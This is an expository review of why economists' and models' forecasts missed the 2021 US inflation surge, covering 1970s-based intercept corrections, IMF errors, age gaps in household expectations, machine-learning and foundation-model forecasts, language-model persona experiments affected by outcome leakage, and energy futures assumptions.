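He assumes that inflation follows the same kind of equation in two regimes, a normal one (N) and one of supply disruption (C), but with a higher constant α in C. If T_N of the T months in the sample are normal and T_C are not, the estimated constant is roughly

α̂ ≈ (T_N/T)α_N + (T_C/T)α_C

His US data run from 1960 to 2020, and the oil-shock years 1973–80 make up 13% of them. Inflation averaged about 9% in those years and a little under 3% in the rest, so the average for the whole sample is about 3.6%, which is too high for a normal year and far too low for a year like 1974. The data for the Bank of England's statistical models start in 1997 and include no such years, so its staff could not have solved the problem by giving some past observations more weight.

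His benchmark is an autoregression with an extra term for last month's error:

yₜ = α + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

Here y is the monthly rise in the US consumer price index (CPI), expressed as an annual rate. With his estimates of 0.86 for ρ and −0.44 for θ, a one-point surprise this month raises next month's forecast by only 0.42 points, because the equation treats about half of any jump as noise. Starting from December 2020, the equation predicted average inflation of 3.52% for 2021.

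Models designed to allow for change did worse. A Markov-switching model, which moves between a low-inflation and a high-inflation state with estimated probabilities, predicted 3.29% because its estimated probability of the high state in December 2020 was close to zero. A model with drifting coefficients predicted 1.73% because the weak prices of 2020 had pulled its coefficients down. Tests for a break would not have helped either, because the data did not yet contain the change.

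### The forecasts for 2021

Stevanović sets a range of US forecasts beside the average of the twelve monthly inflation rates, which was 6.93%.

| Source | What it measures | First figure in 2021 (%) | Average over 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | CPI inflation, current year | 2.48 (February) | 3.89 |
| Blue Chip consensus | CPI inflation, current year | 2.0 (January) | 3.37 |
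| Congressional Budget Office | CPI inflation, current year | 1.9 (February) | 2.65 |
| Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee | A different index, for consumer spending | 2.4 (March) | 3.83 |
| Cleveland Fed's daily model | CPI inflation, current year | 1.51 (January) | 4.49 |
| Atlanta Fed's business survey | Firms' unit costs, next 12 months | 2.2 (January) | 2.82 |

He warns that this is not a controlled comparison, and the differences matter. By December the Blue Chip forecasters had seen nearly all of the year's data and almost agreed with one another, yet their consensus was only 4.6%, 2.3 points below 6.93%. The gap is probably there because the two figures measure different things. Consumer prices averaged 4.7% more in 2021 than in 2020, which 4.6% would forecast well, while 6.93% is close to the rise from December 2020 to December 2021. Measured against 4.7%, the January consensus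 was 2.7 points too low, rather than 4.9.

That was still a very large miss, and few forecasters had allowed for it. In January the ten highest Blue Chip forecasts averaged only 0.8 points more than the ten lowest, so even the highest ten cannot have averaged more than 2.8%. Summers (2022) noted in the Washington Post that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had seen essentially no chance of core inflation above 4% in 2021; the actual rate was 4.9%.

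### The same errors in other countries

Forecasters at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made similar mistakes about much of the world, as Koch and Noureldin (2023) show in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*. The Fund's January forecasts of headline inflation for the year were too high by an average of 0.1 percentage points in 2010–19, but too low by 1.7 points in 2021. Even its one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 75 economies were too low by about 1.8 points on average between early 2021 and the third quarter of 2022.

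They also tested whether the Fund revised its forecasts too slowly. For each country they estimated

error = a + b × latest revision

If forecasters' revisions reflect all the news, they should not predict the remaining error, so b should be zero. A positive b means that forecasters revised their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. It was positive and statistically significant in 21 of 54 countries, and countries with a larger b had larger errors. But the data include the surge, when the reopening, the supply shortages and then the invasion of Ukraine all pushed prices up. A run of fresh shocks in one direction produces a positive b even if forecasters respond fully to each one.

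For core inflation in 2021, Koch and Noureldin looked for causes with the benefit of hindsight. Errors were larger in countries where

- output recovered faster than the Fund had expected
- strong demand, more than weak supply, caused the strain on supply chains
- goods prices rose fast relative to services prices, as spending moved from services to goods
- job vacancies rose relative to the number of unemployed people.

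The evidence on goods and services is partly circular, because goods prices are themselves part of core inflation, and it covers only 17 countries. The evidence on output is more informative. Each extra point of unexpected growth went with 0.40 points of unexpected core inflation, while the estimated effect of output on inflation in 2000–19 was about 0.15. The two slopes are not strictly comparable, because the first compares forecast errors across countries in a single year, but a gap would be expected given the earlier sample. Economies rarely ran short of capacity in that period, so forecasters had little evidence of how steeply prices rise when they do.

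The Fund's forecasters did have one warning sign at the time, the size of the support packages that governments announced in 2020. Among advanced economies, an extra 10% of GDP in support was associated with an error in core inflation forecasts about 0.7 percentage points larger. The result loses statistical significance without Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States. Larger packages were not associated with larger errors in growth forecasts, so Koch and Noureldin think forecasters underestimated the limits on supply more than the boost to demand. In a shorter article, *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge* (2023), they suggest that advisers could have told governments to "reduce their speed somewhat back in 2020", but they accept that too little support risked lasting economic damage.

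### Three ways to borrow from the 1970s

If the sample contains too few months like those ahead, a forecaster can give the relevant ones more influence. Stevanović tried three ways of doing this, all with data ending in December 2020.

The simplest is an intercept correction that borrows its errors from another decade:

1. Estimate the equation on data up to January 1978.
2. Use it to forecast the next 12 months.
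3. Record the error at each horizon. Three months ahead, for example, the forecast was 5.1 points too low.
4. Add each error to the 2021 forecast at the same horizon, so that the figure for March 2021 goes from 3.47% to 8.55%.

The corrected forecasts average 6.83%, almost exactly the actual inflation rate. A more cautious correction averages the errors over 96 starting dates between 1973 and 1980, including dates just before inflation fell, and gives 5.00%.

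His second method re-estimates the equation using only data from 1973–80. The constant α rises from 0.49 to 0.83 and ρ from 0.86 to 0.90. The average to which the forecast returns, α/(1 − ρ), therefore rises from 3.5% to 8.3%. The forecast for 2021 starts at 4.4% in January, climbs to 7.5% by December and averages 6.19%.

The third method keeps every month but weights it by how closely its oil market resembled that of December 2020:

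weight of month t ∝ exp(−½((zₜ − z_T)/b)²)

Here z is the monthly change in the price of US crude oil, expressed as an annual rate, and z_T is its value in December 2020. The parameter b, set at about 23, determines how fast the weight falls as the difference between z and z_T grows. A month whose z differs from z_T by 23 points gets 61% of the weight of an identical month, and one that differs by 70 points gets about 1%. The weighted sample is equivalent to 33 months of data, compared with 732 before weighting. The average forecast is 7.82%.

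The monthly forecasts are much less impressive than the annual averages. The last column gives the average size of the monthly errors, calculated from his monthly figures.

| Forecast | Average for 2021 (%) | Error in the average (points) | Typical monthly error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.52 | +3.41 | 3.5 |
| Errors of 1978–79 added | 6.83 | +0.10 | 2.8 |
| Average errors of 1973–80 added | 5.00 | +1.93 | 2.6 |
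| Re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.19 | +0.74 | 2.1 |
| Weighted by oil prices | 7.82 | −0.89 | 1.9 |

Adding the errors of 1978–79 removed nearly all of the error in the annual average but only a fifth of the typical monthly error. The adjusted forecast was 4.65% for October, when the actual rate was 11.51%, and 8.28% for August, when it was 3.41%. Stevanović argues that the annual average was the figure that mattered, because policymakers in early 2021 needed to know whether inflation would be high that year. That is reasonable, but much of the method's apparent precision comes from monthly errors that happened to cancel out.

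He also applied the methods to eight other US price indices. The 1973–80 equation came closest to the actual figure for five of them, the oil-price weights for two and the errors of 1978–79 for one (nonferrous metals), but nobody could have known beforehand which method would be most accurate. The oil-price weights worked best for intermediate goods, but for core consumer prices they gave a forecast of 2.21%, almost the same as the uncorrected one, when the actual figure was 5.34%.

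### Would the same method have given false alarms?

All these corrections raised the forecast, and any method that does so will look good in a year of high inflation. A proper test requires years in which a forecaster might have used the 1970s as a precedent but inflation then stayed low. Stevanović checks one other year, 1979, using the first oil shock as the precedent. The uncorrected forecast was 8.00% and actual inflation was 12.45%. Adding the errors of 1973 gave 12.92%, re-estimating on 1973–75 gave 9.08%, and the oil-price weights gave 7.71%, which was worse than no correction. This is useful evidence that the methods weren't simply fitted to 2021, but inflation surged in 1979 too.

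His equation for 1973–80 allows a rough test on other years. Ignoring the term for last month's error, its average forecast for the next 12 months is

8.3 − 0.54 × (8.3 − current inflation)

The next table applies this formula, using the previous year's inflation rate as current inflation. The outcome is the December-to-December rise in the CPI.

| Year | Conditions the winter before | Current inflation (%) | Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) |
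|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oil up by nearly half in a year, Federal Reserve cutting rates | 4.1 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| 2011 | Oil up by a fifth, rates near zero, central bank buying bonds | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 2021 | Oil recovering from a collapse, rates near zero, shortages | 1.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

His own forecast for 2021 is higher mainly because it starts from December 2020 alone, when prices were rising faster than over the year as a whole. A forecaster who expected a repeat of the 1970s because of the oil price in late 2007 would have forecast inflation about six points too high. The same comparison in 2011 would have produced an error of 1.6 points, larger than the error from forecasting the 2% target.

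Some false alarms are worth accepting. Suppose that the ordinary forecast is 2%, the borrowed one is 5%, and inflation turns out to be either 2% or 7%. Borrowing reduces the squared error from 25 to 4 in a surge and raises it from 0 to 9 in a calm year, so it lowers the average squared error if more than 30% of the alarms are right. This calculation leaves out the other harm that would result if a central bank raised interest rates at every alarm.

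Stevanović's reply that the warning signs were visible in December 2020 is somewhat persuasive here. Besides strained supply chains and loose monetary policy, he points to exceptionally loose fiscal policy and to oil prices that were recovering about as fast as they rose early in the 1973 embargo. A forecaster who required all of these signs would have ignored 2008 and 2011, when there were no comparable shortages.

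His measure of the shortages, the Global Supply Chain Pressure Index, is weaker support than it seems. New York Fed researchers introduced it in January 2022 (New York Fed, 2022), so forecasters in 2020 could see high shipping costs and slow deliveries, but not the index that shows how unusual they were. He puts it at 4.0 standard deviations above its average in December 2020. That looks high, since FreightWaves (2022) reported 4.43 and 4.37 for October and November 2021, and the Turkish Ministry of Trade's *Global Supply Chain Pressures Remain High But May Have Begun To Moderate* (2022) describes a dramatic rise before then, through the winter of 2020 and the recovery that followed.

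His forecasts from May 2021, which used the 1970s as a precedent, are better evidence. They were far above any others available. He attributes the idea partly to having lived through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia. By May 2021, however, inflation had been rising for several months, so the exercise was easier than the one that starts in December 2020.

A year earlier, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020) had tried the same approach with a different precedent. In *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, they corrected forecasts of US output with the errors that their models had made in the 2008 financial crisis. This was sensible because both episodes brought a very large shock and a jump in uncertainty. The correction improved the estimate for the first quarter of 2020, but it also implied a much slower recovery. Without it, nearly all their models based on industrial production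 correctly predicted that output would regain its pre-pandemic level during 2021. So in real time the method worked for inflation but gave a misleading forecast of the recovery. Foroni and colleagues warned that unnecessary corrections can substantially reduce accuracy, and that judging methods only on extreme events can favour ones that do very badly on average.

Borrowing from the 1970s also assumes that inflation moves between a few recurring regimes, whereas Frydman and Tabor argue that its shifts don't recur. Stevanović cites research that ordinary economic forces, working with unusual intensity, explain the Covid period, which supports his approach. But the 1970s are the only precedent he finds in postwar US data, and one earlier case is little evidence of how often such a configuration leads to high inflation.

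### People who remembered the 1970s

Some households did expect higher inflation. In its Survey of Consumer Expectations, the New York Fed asks Americans each month what they expect inflation to be a year later. Stevanović compared respondents over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, with those under 40. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the CPI, the median answer was 4.0% among the older group and 3.0% among the younger. By the middle of the year the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group's expectations stayed below 5% all year. The gap had been about half a point before 2020, reached almost two points in mid-2021 and disappeared by 2024. Older respondents were also more confident in their answers.

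He explains this with a theory of learning from lived experience by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel. Each person in effect estimates an autoregression on the inflation of their own lifetime, and corrects it after each surprise by a fraction θ/age. If θ is 3 and age is counted in quarters, a 30-year-old gives the latest quarter a weight of 2.5% and a 70-year-old about 1%. The theory implies that

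- people who lived through the 1970s expect a higher average and think that inflation lasts longer once it rises
- young people change their estimates faster, so the gap closes as they live through inflation themselves.

Both fit the broad pattern. The widening gap in early 2021 is harder to explain, because young people should have been adjusting faster. It fits only if older people's belief that high inflation lasts was strong enough to outweigh young people's faster adjustment.

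People over 60 and people under 40 differ in more than memory, including what they buy and where they get their news, and Stevanović acknowledges that the survey comparison does not control for such differences. He tried to isolate the effect of memory by having language models play older and younger economists. He also cites laboratory work by Salle, Gorodnichenko and Coibion, in which people who went through a simulation of past inflation changed their expectations durably. That is better evidence that experience shapes beliefs, but it does not show that the beliefs become more accurate. The older group already expected more inflation than the younger one in the calm years before 2020, and a group that always expects half a point more will seem to have foreseen any surge. Even the under-40s expected 3.0% in February 2021, above the Blue Chip consensus of 2.3%, which is hard to attribute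 to memories of the 1970s.

### The economists who warned early

A few prominent economists warned about the size of President Biden's $1.9 trillion relief plan. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, did so in the Washington Post that February, in *The Biden Stimulus Is Admirably Ambitious* (2021). He saw a chance of "inflationary pressures of a kind we have not seen in a generation", as quoted in The Nation's *Larry Summers Is Still Worth Ignoring*. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, agreed. Naked Capitalism's *A Big Fiscal Push is Urgent, The Risk of Overheating Is Small* (2021) lists John Taylor, Greg Mankiw and Bill Dudley with similar concerns. On the other side it names Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell, Paul Krugman and Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's chief economist.

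The warnings relied on arithmetic, not a forecasting model. According to Noahpinion's *Larry Summers' misplaced stimulus anxiety*, Summers compared the stimulus with the output gap, the difference between what the economy was producing and what it could produce. The 2009 stimulus had been worth about half of the gap. Biden's plan would supply around $150 billion a month, at least three times the gap. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *How Much Would the American Rescue Plan Overshoot the Output Gap?* also found that the plan could close the official estimate of the gap two to three times over. Blanchard thought about $1 trillion would be enough. In an interview quoted by The Fiscal Times, he worried that the economy could not increase production enough to meet the extra demand.

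Their opponents mostly accepted that demand would be strong but doubted that it would raise prices much. Gopinath (2021), in *Structural Factors and Central Bank Credibility Limit Inflation Risks*, pointed out that US inflation had stayed remarkably stable while unemployment fell from 10% in 2009 to 3.5% in 2019. The IMF expected the plan to raise GDP by a cumulative 5–6% over three years and inflation to reach about 2.25% in 2022.

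Koch and Noureldin's slope estimates depended heavily on the choice of sample. If demand pushed output 5% above capacity, inflation would rise by about 0.75 percentage points using their slope for 2000–19, and by two points using their slope for 2021. Gopinath noted that the G7 governments had spent 14% of GDP in 2020, compared with 4% in 2008–10, and that released savings could lead to a recovery that defied projections based on recent experience.

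Others drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of a precedent. A June article published by Common Dreams (2021) blamed most of the price pressure on short-term bottlenecks and called worries about overheating premature because of the deep uncertainty. Tankersley and Smialek, in *Biden and the Fed Leave 1970s Inflation Fears Behind*, reported that policymakers were dismissing the risk of inflation after years of dire predictions that had not come true. A test of the 1970s analogy would need to count those false alarms.

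It is still disputed whether the early critics were right for the right reasons. Blanchard and Ben Bernanke's *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023) uses a model of prices, wages and expectations, and concludes that most of the surge came from shocks to prices, such as costlier commodities and shortages in particular industries, rather than from an overheated labour market. Kanebridge News' *Why Inflation Erupted* quotes their verdict that the critics' forecasts were "even too optimistic", but that much of the inflation came from sources other than those the critics had warned about. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Bernanke and Blanchard's Obsession with the Wage-Price Spiral*, the same results imply that supply caused two-thirds to three-quarters of the surge.

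That reading may understate the role of demand. Blanchard and Bernanke say that commodity prices rose partly because aggregate demand was strong, so some of the price shocks in their model could be delayed effects of the stimulus. The economist Jason Furman, in comments on the study (2023), praised it but thought it did not settle one of the biggest debates. In earlier work, which Koch and Noureldin cite, he argued that supply problems might have raised prices less without such a strong recovery in demand. Stevanović roughly estimates that without the demand shocks of the last three quarters of 2021, peak inflation would have been about 2.5 points lower.

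Blanchard's worry that production could not keep up with demand describes the goods market in 2021 fairly well, even though the labour market was not the main channel. Blanchard and Bernanke also find that tight labour markets affect wages and inflation more persistently than shocks to product prices do. Labour market tightness, the mechanism the critics stressed, may therefore have mattered more to the slow return to 2% than to the surge.

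## Machine learning and language models when the future leaves the training data

Most of the equations that missed the inflation of 2021 were simple, but more flexible methods with more data did no better on average in a test by Stevanović. He trained five machine-learning models on about 128 monthly US series ending in December 2020 and used them to forecast inflation in each month of 2021. Three were linear regressions that penalise large coefficients, one was a random forest and one was a neural network. Their average forecast was 3.00%, further from the outcome of 6.93% than the 3.52% from his simple equation. When he re-estimated the models on each month's new data, they began to react in May 2021 but still projected a quick return to the old rates.

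### Why a tree cannot forecast a record

A regression tree sorts past observations into groups with yes-or-no questions. Its forecast for a new case is the average outcome of the group, or leaf, into which the case falls. Suppose that in six past quarters import costs rose by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, and inflation was 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5%. A tree that asks only whether costs rose by less than 3% has two leaves:

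- less than 3%: (1 + 1.5 + 2)/3 = 1.5%
- 3% or more: (2.5 + 3 + 3.5)/3 = 3%

If costs rise by 20%, the tree forecasts 3% inflation, the same as for a 3% rise. Adding more questions barely helps, because even if every past quarter had its own leaf, the forecast would be 3.5%, the highest inflation rate in the data. A straight line through the same six points, inflation = 1 + 0.5 × cost rise, gives 11%.

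A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a different random part of the data, so its forecast can't exceed the highest outcome in that data. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, apply the same limit to boosted trees, in which each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones. The limit is slightly looser there, because corrections based on different variables can add up to more than any past outcome, but each correction still stops growing once its variable passes the tree's last threshold. They also note that the limit has the advantage of preventing implausible forecasts.

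A tree can forecast higher inflation than any in its training data if it predicts the change in inflation instead of the level. If the largest past rise in a quarter was one point, its forecast when inflation is 5% can be as high as 6%. Another method, the macroeconomic random forest, puts a small linear equation in each leaf, so it can extrapolate beyond the training data as a linear model does. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested it on UK data that included the start of the pandemic but ended before inflation rose. Some versions predicted unprecedented values for hours worked without falsely predicting collapses in employment and house prices.

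The ceiling can't explain Stevanović's result, however. His sample began in 1960, so it included the high inflation of the 1970s, and a forest trained on it could have forecast 7%. Given the conditions of December 2020, most of the trees probably based their forecasts on months when inflation was low.

### A branch for the pandemic months

Trees cope better with extreme observations that are already in the data. Huber, Koop and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs*, fitted a single tree to German GDP growth, first with data to the end of 2019 and then with data to mid-2020. In the first tree, one leaf groups the 19 months that followed reasonable GDP growth and strong growth in industrial production, and forecasts growth of about 1.6%. The second tree adds one split at the top, on whether industrial production fell by more than about 17%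 in the previous month. This split puts the six pandemic months on their own branch and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, whereas those months would change a linear model's coefficients.

This works like a dummy variable that the algorithm finds automatically. Huber and colleagues' full model adds up 250 trees for each variable in a vector autoregression. They used it to estimate current GDP growth in Germany, Spain, France and Italy. Up to 2019 it was mostly slightly better than a linear model, and its advantage grew substantially once they included the first half of 2020. The gain came mainly because the model quickly widened its range of likely outcomes, which gave more probability to a collapse.

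The target was output, though, and the isolated branch would have helped little in forecasting inflation a year later because it applies only after a collapse in production. By spring 2021 production was recovering, so the tree would have used its older branches, which reflect the years before the pandemic.

### Extrapolation without assurance

A linear model's forecasts have no upper limit, but its forecast of 11% in the example assumes that a 20% rise in costs has four times the effect of a 5% rise. Nothing in the six quarters tests that assumption.

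Neural networks make the problem worse because they can bend. A common building block gives zero below some threshold and rises in a straight line above it. A network of such blocks therefore continues in a straight line beyond the data, with a slope that may depend on a few observations at the edge. Suppose that a network has learned

inflation = 1 + 0.5x + a × max(0, x − 4.8)

where x is the rise in costs. With a equal to −0.5, 0 or 0.5, the three versions agree exactly on five of the six past quarters and differ by only 0.1 points on the sixth. If costs rise by 20%, they forecast 3.4%, 11% and 18.6%. Forecasters often average several networks, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did with five, which makes the result depend less on chance but adds no information about the right slope.

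Kernel methods base their forecasts on how similar past periods are to the present. The formula for similarity, called the kernel, is often the bell-shaped one that Stevanović used for his oil-price weights, applied to many variables at once. These methods can forecast values above any in the sample when current conditions are near the edge of the past data, but when conditions are far outside it, no past quarter is similar and the forecast returns to the sample average.

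### Inflation forecasts in calm and turbulent years

Clark, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, used a kernel method called a Gaussian process, which does not fix the shape of the relation between inflation and its predictors in advance. They combined it with an ordinary regression:

fit = (1 − ω) × flexible fit + ω × linear fit

The data determine ω, so the model can become almost linear if nonlinearity doesn't help. The errors can follow a mixture of many normal distributions, which allows for large or lopsided shocks. The model forecasts quarterly US consumer prices one and four quarters ahead. The evaluation covers 1980–2021 and compares these forecasts with those from a model that splits inflation into a drifting trend and noise, a benchmark that is very hard to beat.

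The flexible models were somewhat more accurate over the whole period and much more accurate in 2020–21. Most of the gain came from the flexible curve, not the flexible errors. The models captured the risk of unusually low inflation better than the risk of unusually high inflation, which Clark and colleagues suggest may be due to the long period of low inflation in the sample. Their data ended in the third quarter of 2021, when US inflation was still rising, so they could not test the models at the peak or afterwards.

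Later comparisons include those years. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) forecasts US inflation with models trained on quarterly data from 1961 and re-estimated every two years. The table gives each method's typical error (RMSE) divided by that of an autoregression with four lags, so a figure below 1 means the method was more accurate than the autoregression. The later period runs from the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2025.

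| Method | One quarter ahead, 2007–19 | One quarter ahead, 2021–25 | One year ahead, 2007–19 | One year ahead, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Boosted trees | 1.06 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| Boosted trees with linear terms | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
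| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the calm period, every method beat the autoregression a year ahead, and the survey was the most accurate at both horizons. After 2020, all the tree-based methods were less accurate than the autoregression. Linear terms removed most of this loss in accuracy at one quarter but little of it at one year. The survey's one-quarter forecasts went from the most accurate in the table to the least accurate.

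Kernel ridge regression, which gives the same central forecast as a Gaussian process with the same kernel, was the exception. This supports Clark and colleagues' earlier finding, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues had also found the method useful for UK consumer prices. It may have done well because it could draw on the quarters of the 1970s that most resembled 2021, but it may simply have benefited from falling back towards the average when inflation fell. The later period has only 17 quarters, and the results for 2007–19 would not have led a forecaster to choose this method over the others.

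*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) gives a reason for caution about kernels. Annual US inflation peaked at 8.98% in 2022. Forecasts made three months earlier were too low by 0.4 points for a random walk, about 0.7 points for both an autoregression and a Phillips curve, and 2.5 points for support vector regression, which also usually relies on a kernel. This was a fairly easy test, as forecasts of an annual rate only three months ahead usually are.

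Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, used the individual shop prices behind the UK CPI to forecast monthly inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. For each of 11 spending categories, they calculated the share of prices that didn't change, the average of the changes that did occur and nine points on the distribution of those changes. With 12 months of lags, this gives 1,452 predictors for boosted trees trained on the latest 120 months. They compared the forecasts with those of a seasonal model that uses only past inflation.

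The microdata forecast was less accurate than the simple model at all 24 horizons in 2015–19, but more accurate at 23 of them in 2020–24, by up to about 40% at long horizons. Neither forecast captured the rise in inflation of 2021–22. The gain came in 2023–24, when the microdata model predicted a gradual fall and the simple model predicted that inflation would stay high. By then the trees had been trained on examples of high inflation.

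Chen and colleagues then combined three forecasts, adding one from boosted trees that used macroeconomic series. After each outturn they update the weight w of each forecast:

new w ∝ (0.98w + 0.02/3) × exp(−0.5 × absolute error)

With equal starting weights, a forecast whose error is one point larger than those of the other two falls from a weight of 33% to 23%. The small constant stops any weight from reaching zero, so a forecast that did badly for years can regain weight. The combination was about as accurate as the simple model before 2020 and on average 16% more accurate afterwards. Most of that improvement came without the shop prices, since adding them to a combination of the other two forecasts reduced errors by 2.9% on average.

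Putting all the predictors into one set of boosted trees produced worse forecasts than combining separate forecasts, especially before 2020. The combination weights could not respond to the surge while it was beginning, because the error of a 12-month forecast is known only after 12 months. The weight on the microdata in the 12-month forecast peaked in 2023.

### Foundation models for time series

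A time-series foundation model learns from a very large collection of unrelated series, such as electricity use, shop sales, web traffic and weather. It can then forecast a new series from its history without re-estimation. Developers hope that patterns such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden jumps carry over between fields. That could help with a shock that has no precedent in a country's own data, although a jump in inflation may not fade at the same rate as a jump in web traffic.

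*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tests three families of time series foundation models on forecasts of New Zealand's annual GDP growth one quarter ahead. During the pandemic, in 2020–22, a no-change forecast missed by 6.4 percentage points on average, TimeGPT by 5.6 and the largest version of Moirai by 2.5. The same version of Moirai had missed by only 0.15 points in 2017–19. Its advantage over the no-change forecast in 2020–22 was not statistically significant, partly because there were only 12 quarters. In 2023–24 TimeGPT's errors were almost three times those of the no-change forecast.

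These results are for output, not inflation, and they may overstate Moirai's accuracy. Its training data include economic and financial series, and a test on past data can't rule out that some of these contained the outcomes it was asked to forecast. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, call this temporal contamination. They also identify revision bias, which arises when a model learns from final figures that forecasters did not have at the time. Revisions matter more for GDP than for consumer prices, but they can still affect an inflation model that uses GDP as a predictor.

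Their own model, MACROCAST, avoids both problems. They trained it on about ten million artificial series, then adjusted it for each forecast date with series simulated from standard economic models estimated only on the figures available at that date. The model has one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, which they consider the strongest existing foundation model, and each adjustment takes nine minutes. In a real-time test on a large set of US series, MACROCAST beat a simple autoregression in about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon, and it matched or beat Chronos-2.

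This is good evidence that leakage isn't the only reason foundation models forecast well. It is much weaker evidence about 2021, because a count of wins across many series and four decades gives little weight to one surge in prices. MACROCAST also uses at most about ten years of a series as input, and in December 2020 those ten years contained no high US inflation.

Carriero and colleagues describe more direct evidence from BISTRO, a model that the Bank for International Settlements adapted to its own economic data. It correctly forecast that the 2021 inflation would last. They also cite a study in which Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression by the widest margin in crises. But they say that none of these earlier models excludes both kinds of leakage, so neither result shows how well the models would have forecast at the time.

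### Language models and leaked outcomes

A large language model can also forecast inflation from recent data in a prompt. Its training text includes accounts of earlier inflations, so it has a much wider range of precedents than a model estimated on one country's statistics. Carriero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici in which a language model's inflation forecasts had lower squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons.

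The main flaw in testing language models on past inflation is that their training text may describe the outcome. A model trained in 2024 has processed thousands of articles about the inflation of 2021, and telling it to use only data from before that year doesn't remove their influence. An accurate forecast for 2021 could therefore come from reproducing what those articles reported. A stronger model doesn't solve the problem, because it may reproduce the outcome more accurately.

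Stevanović tried to work around this by measuring the difference between two forecasts from the same model. He wrote a short biography for an "experienced" economist, active since the early 1970s, and another for a "young" one, whose career began in the mid-2000s. A third, neutral prompt had no biography. All three prompts had the same instructions and US data, as published in January, April, July and October 2021. He ran each combination five times on both Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, which produced 120 forecasts.

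The method works if leakage raises or lowers every forecast by the same amount, λ:

(experienced + λ) − (young + λ) = experienced − young

Although the forecasts may be contaminated, the gap between them is not. The table gives the average forecasts for 2021 inflation. The last column is a further calculation that spreads the gap over only the months whose inflation was still unknown.

| Data published in | Experienced (%) | Young (%) | Gap (points) | Gap per month still to forecast (points) |
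|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| April 2021 | 5.33 | 3.63 | 1.70 | 2.27 |
| October 2021 | 6.08 | 5.70 | 0.38 | 1.53 |

The experienced version always forecast higher inflation than the young one, with the neutral version in between. In the explanations that came with the forecasts, the experienced economist treated 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation, while the young one treated it as noise because money growth had not predicted inflation after 2008. Even so, the experienced version's January forecast was three points too low.

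Stevanović expected the gap to narrow, because people with shorter careers should adjust faster to new data. He also cites the narrowing as evidence against uneven leakage, since a model's memory of the outcome doesn't change between dates. The last column weakens both arguments. By October, nine of the twelve months were known and identical in both forecasts, so the annual gap had to shrink. For the remaining three months, the two versions differed by about as much as they had in January.

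The assumption of equal leakage is also doubtful. The experienced biography mentions the 1973 oil embargo, stagflation and the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation under Paul Volcker, which often appear in later articles about 2021. Stevanović acknowledges that these references could leak more of the outcome than the young biography does, which would exaggerate the gap. He replies that textbooks also cover these events and that the young biography mentions the 2008 crisis, which is also common in later commentary.

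Leakage could also make the gap too small. If each forecast is 70% reasoning and 30% memory of the actual 6.93%, the memory raises the lower forecast more, and a true gap of 2.07 points appears as 1.45. The experiment shows that a biography changes a model's forecast, but how much of the effect comes from experience alone is uncertain. It also covers only one year, when inflation was high, so it can't show whether the experienced version would have raised false alarms in years such as 2008 or 2011.

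A forecast recorded before the outcome exists avoids leakage without any such assumption. The energy shock that began in late February 2026 makes this possible for any model whose training ended earlier. The inflation comparisons described here don't cover that shock, since Chen and colleagues' data end in November 2024 and Goulet Coulombe's in early 2025. Researchers can already check forecasts for the first months of the shock, but they must wait until 2027 to score year-ahead forecasts made after the war began.

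## Energy prices as an assumption: what they explain of the errors and what they do not

Central bank forecasts depend on conditioning assumptions as well as on models. The assumed path for energy prices usually comes from futures markets, where traders agree today on a price for oil or gas to be delivered later. After 2021 both the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England attributed much of their forecast errors to this assumption. Energy accounts for a large part of the inflation surge up to late 2022, but it doesn't explain why British inflation stayed above forecast after wholesale gas prices fell.

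### Why forecasters use futures prices

A futures price reflects the views of traders who lose money if they are wrong, and a central bank that uses it does not have to defend its own opinion about the oil market. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022) lists the other institutions that used futures prices for oil, including the IMF, the European Commission, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Japan. The OECD and Australia's central bank assumed that oil prices would stay constant. The Bank of England used futures prices for the first six months and a constant price after that.

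Oil futures prices reflect factors such as storage costs as well as expected oil prices. In *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024) found that ECB projections of energy inflation were unbiased up to five quarters ahead but biased beyond that, and they think distant oil futures are probably the reason.

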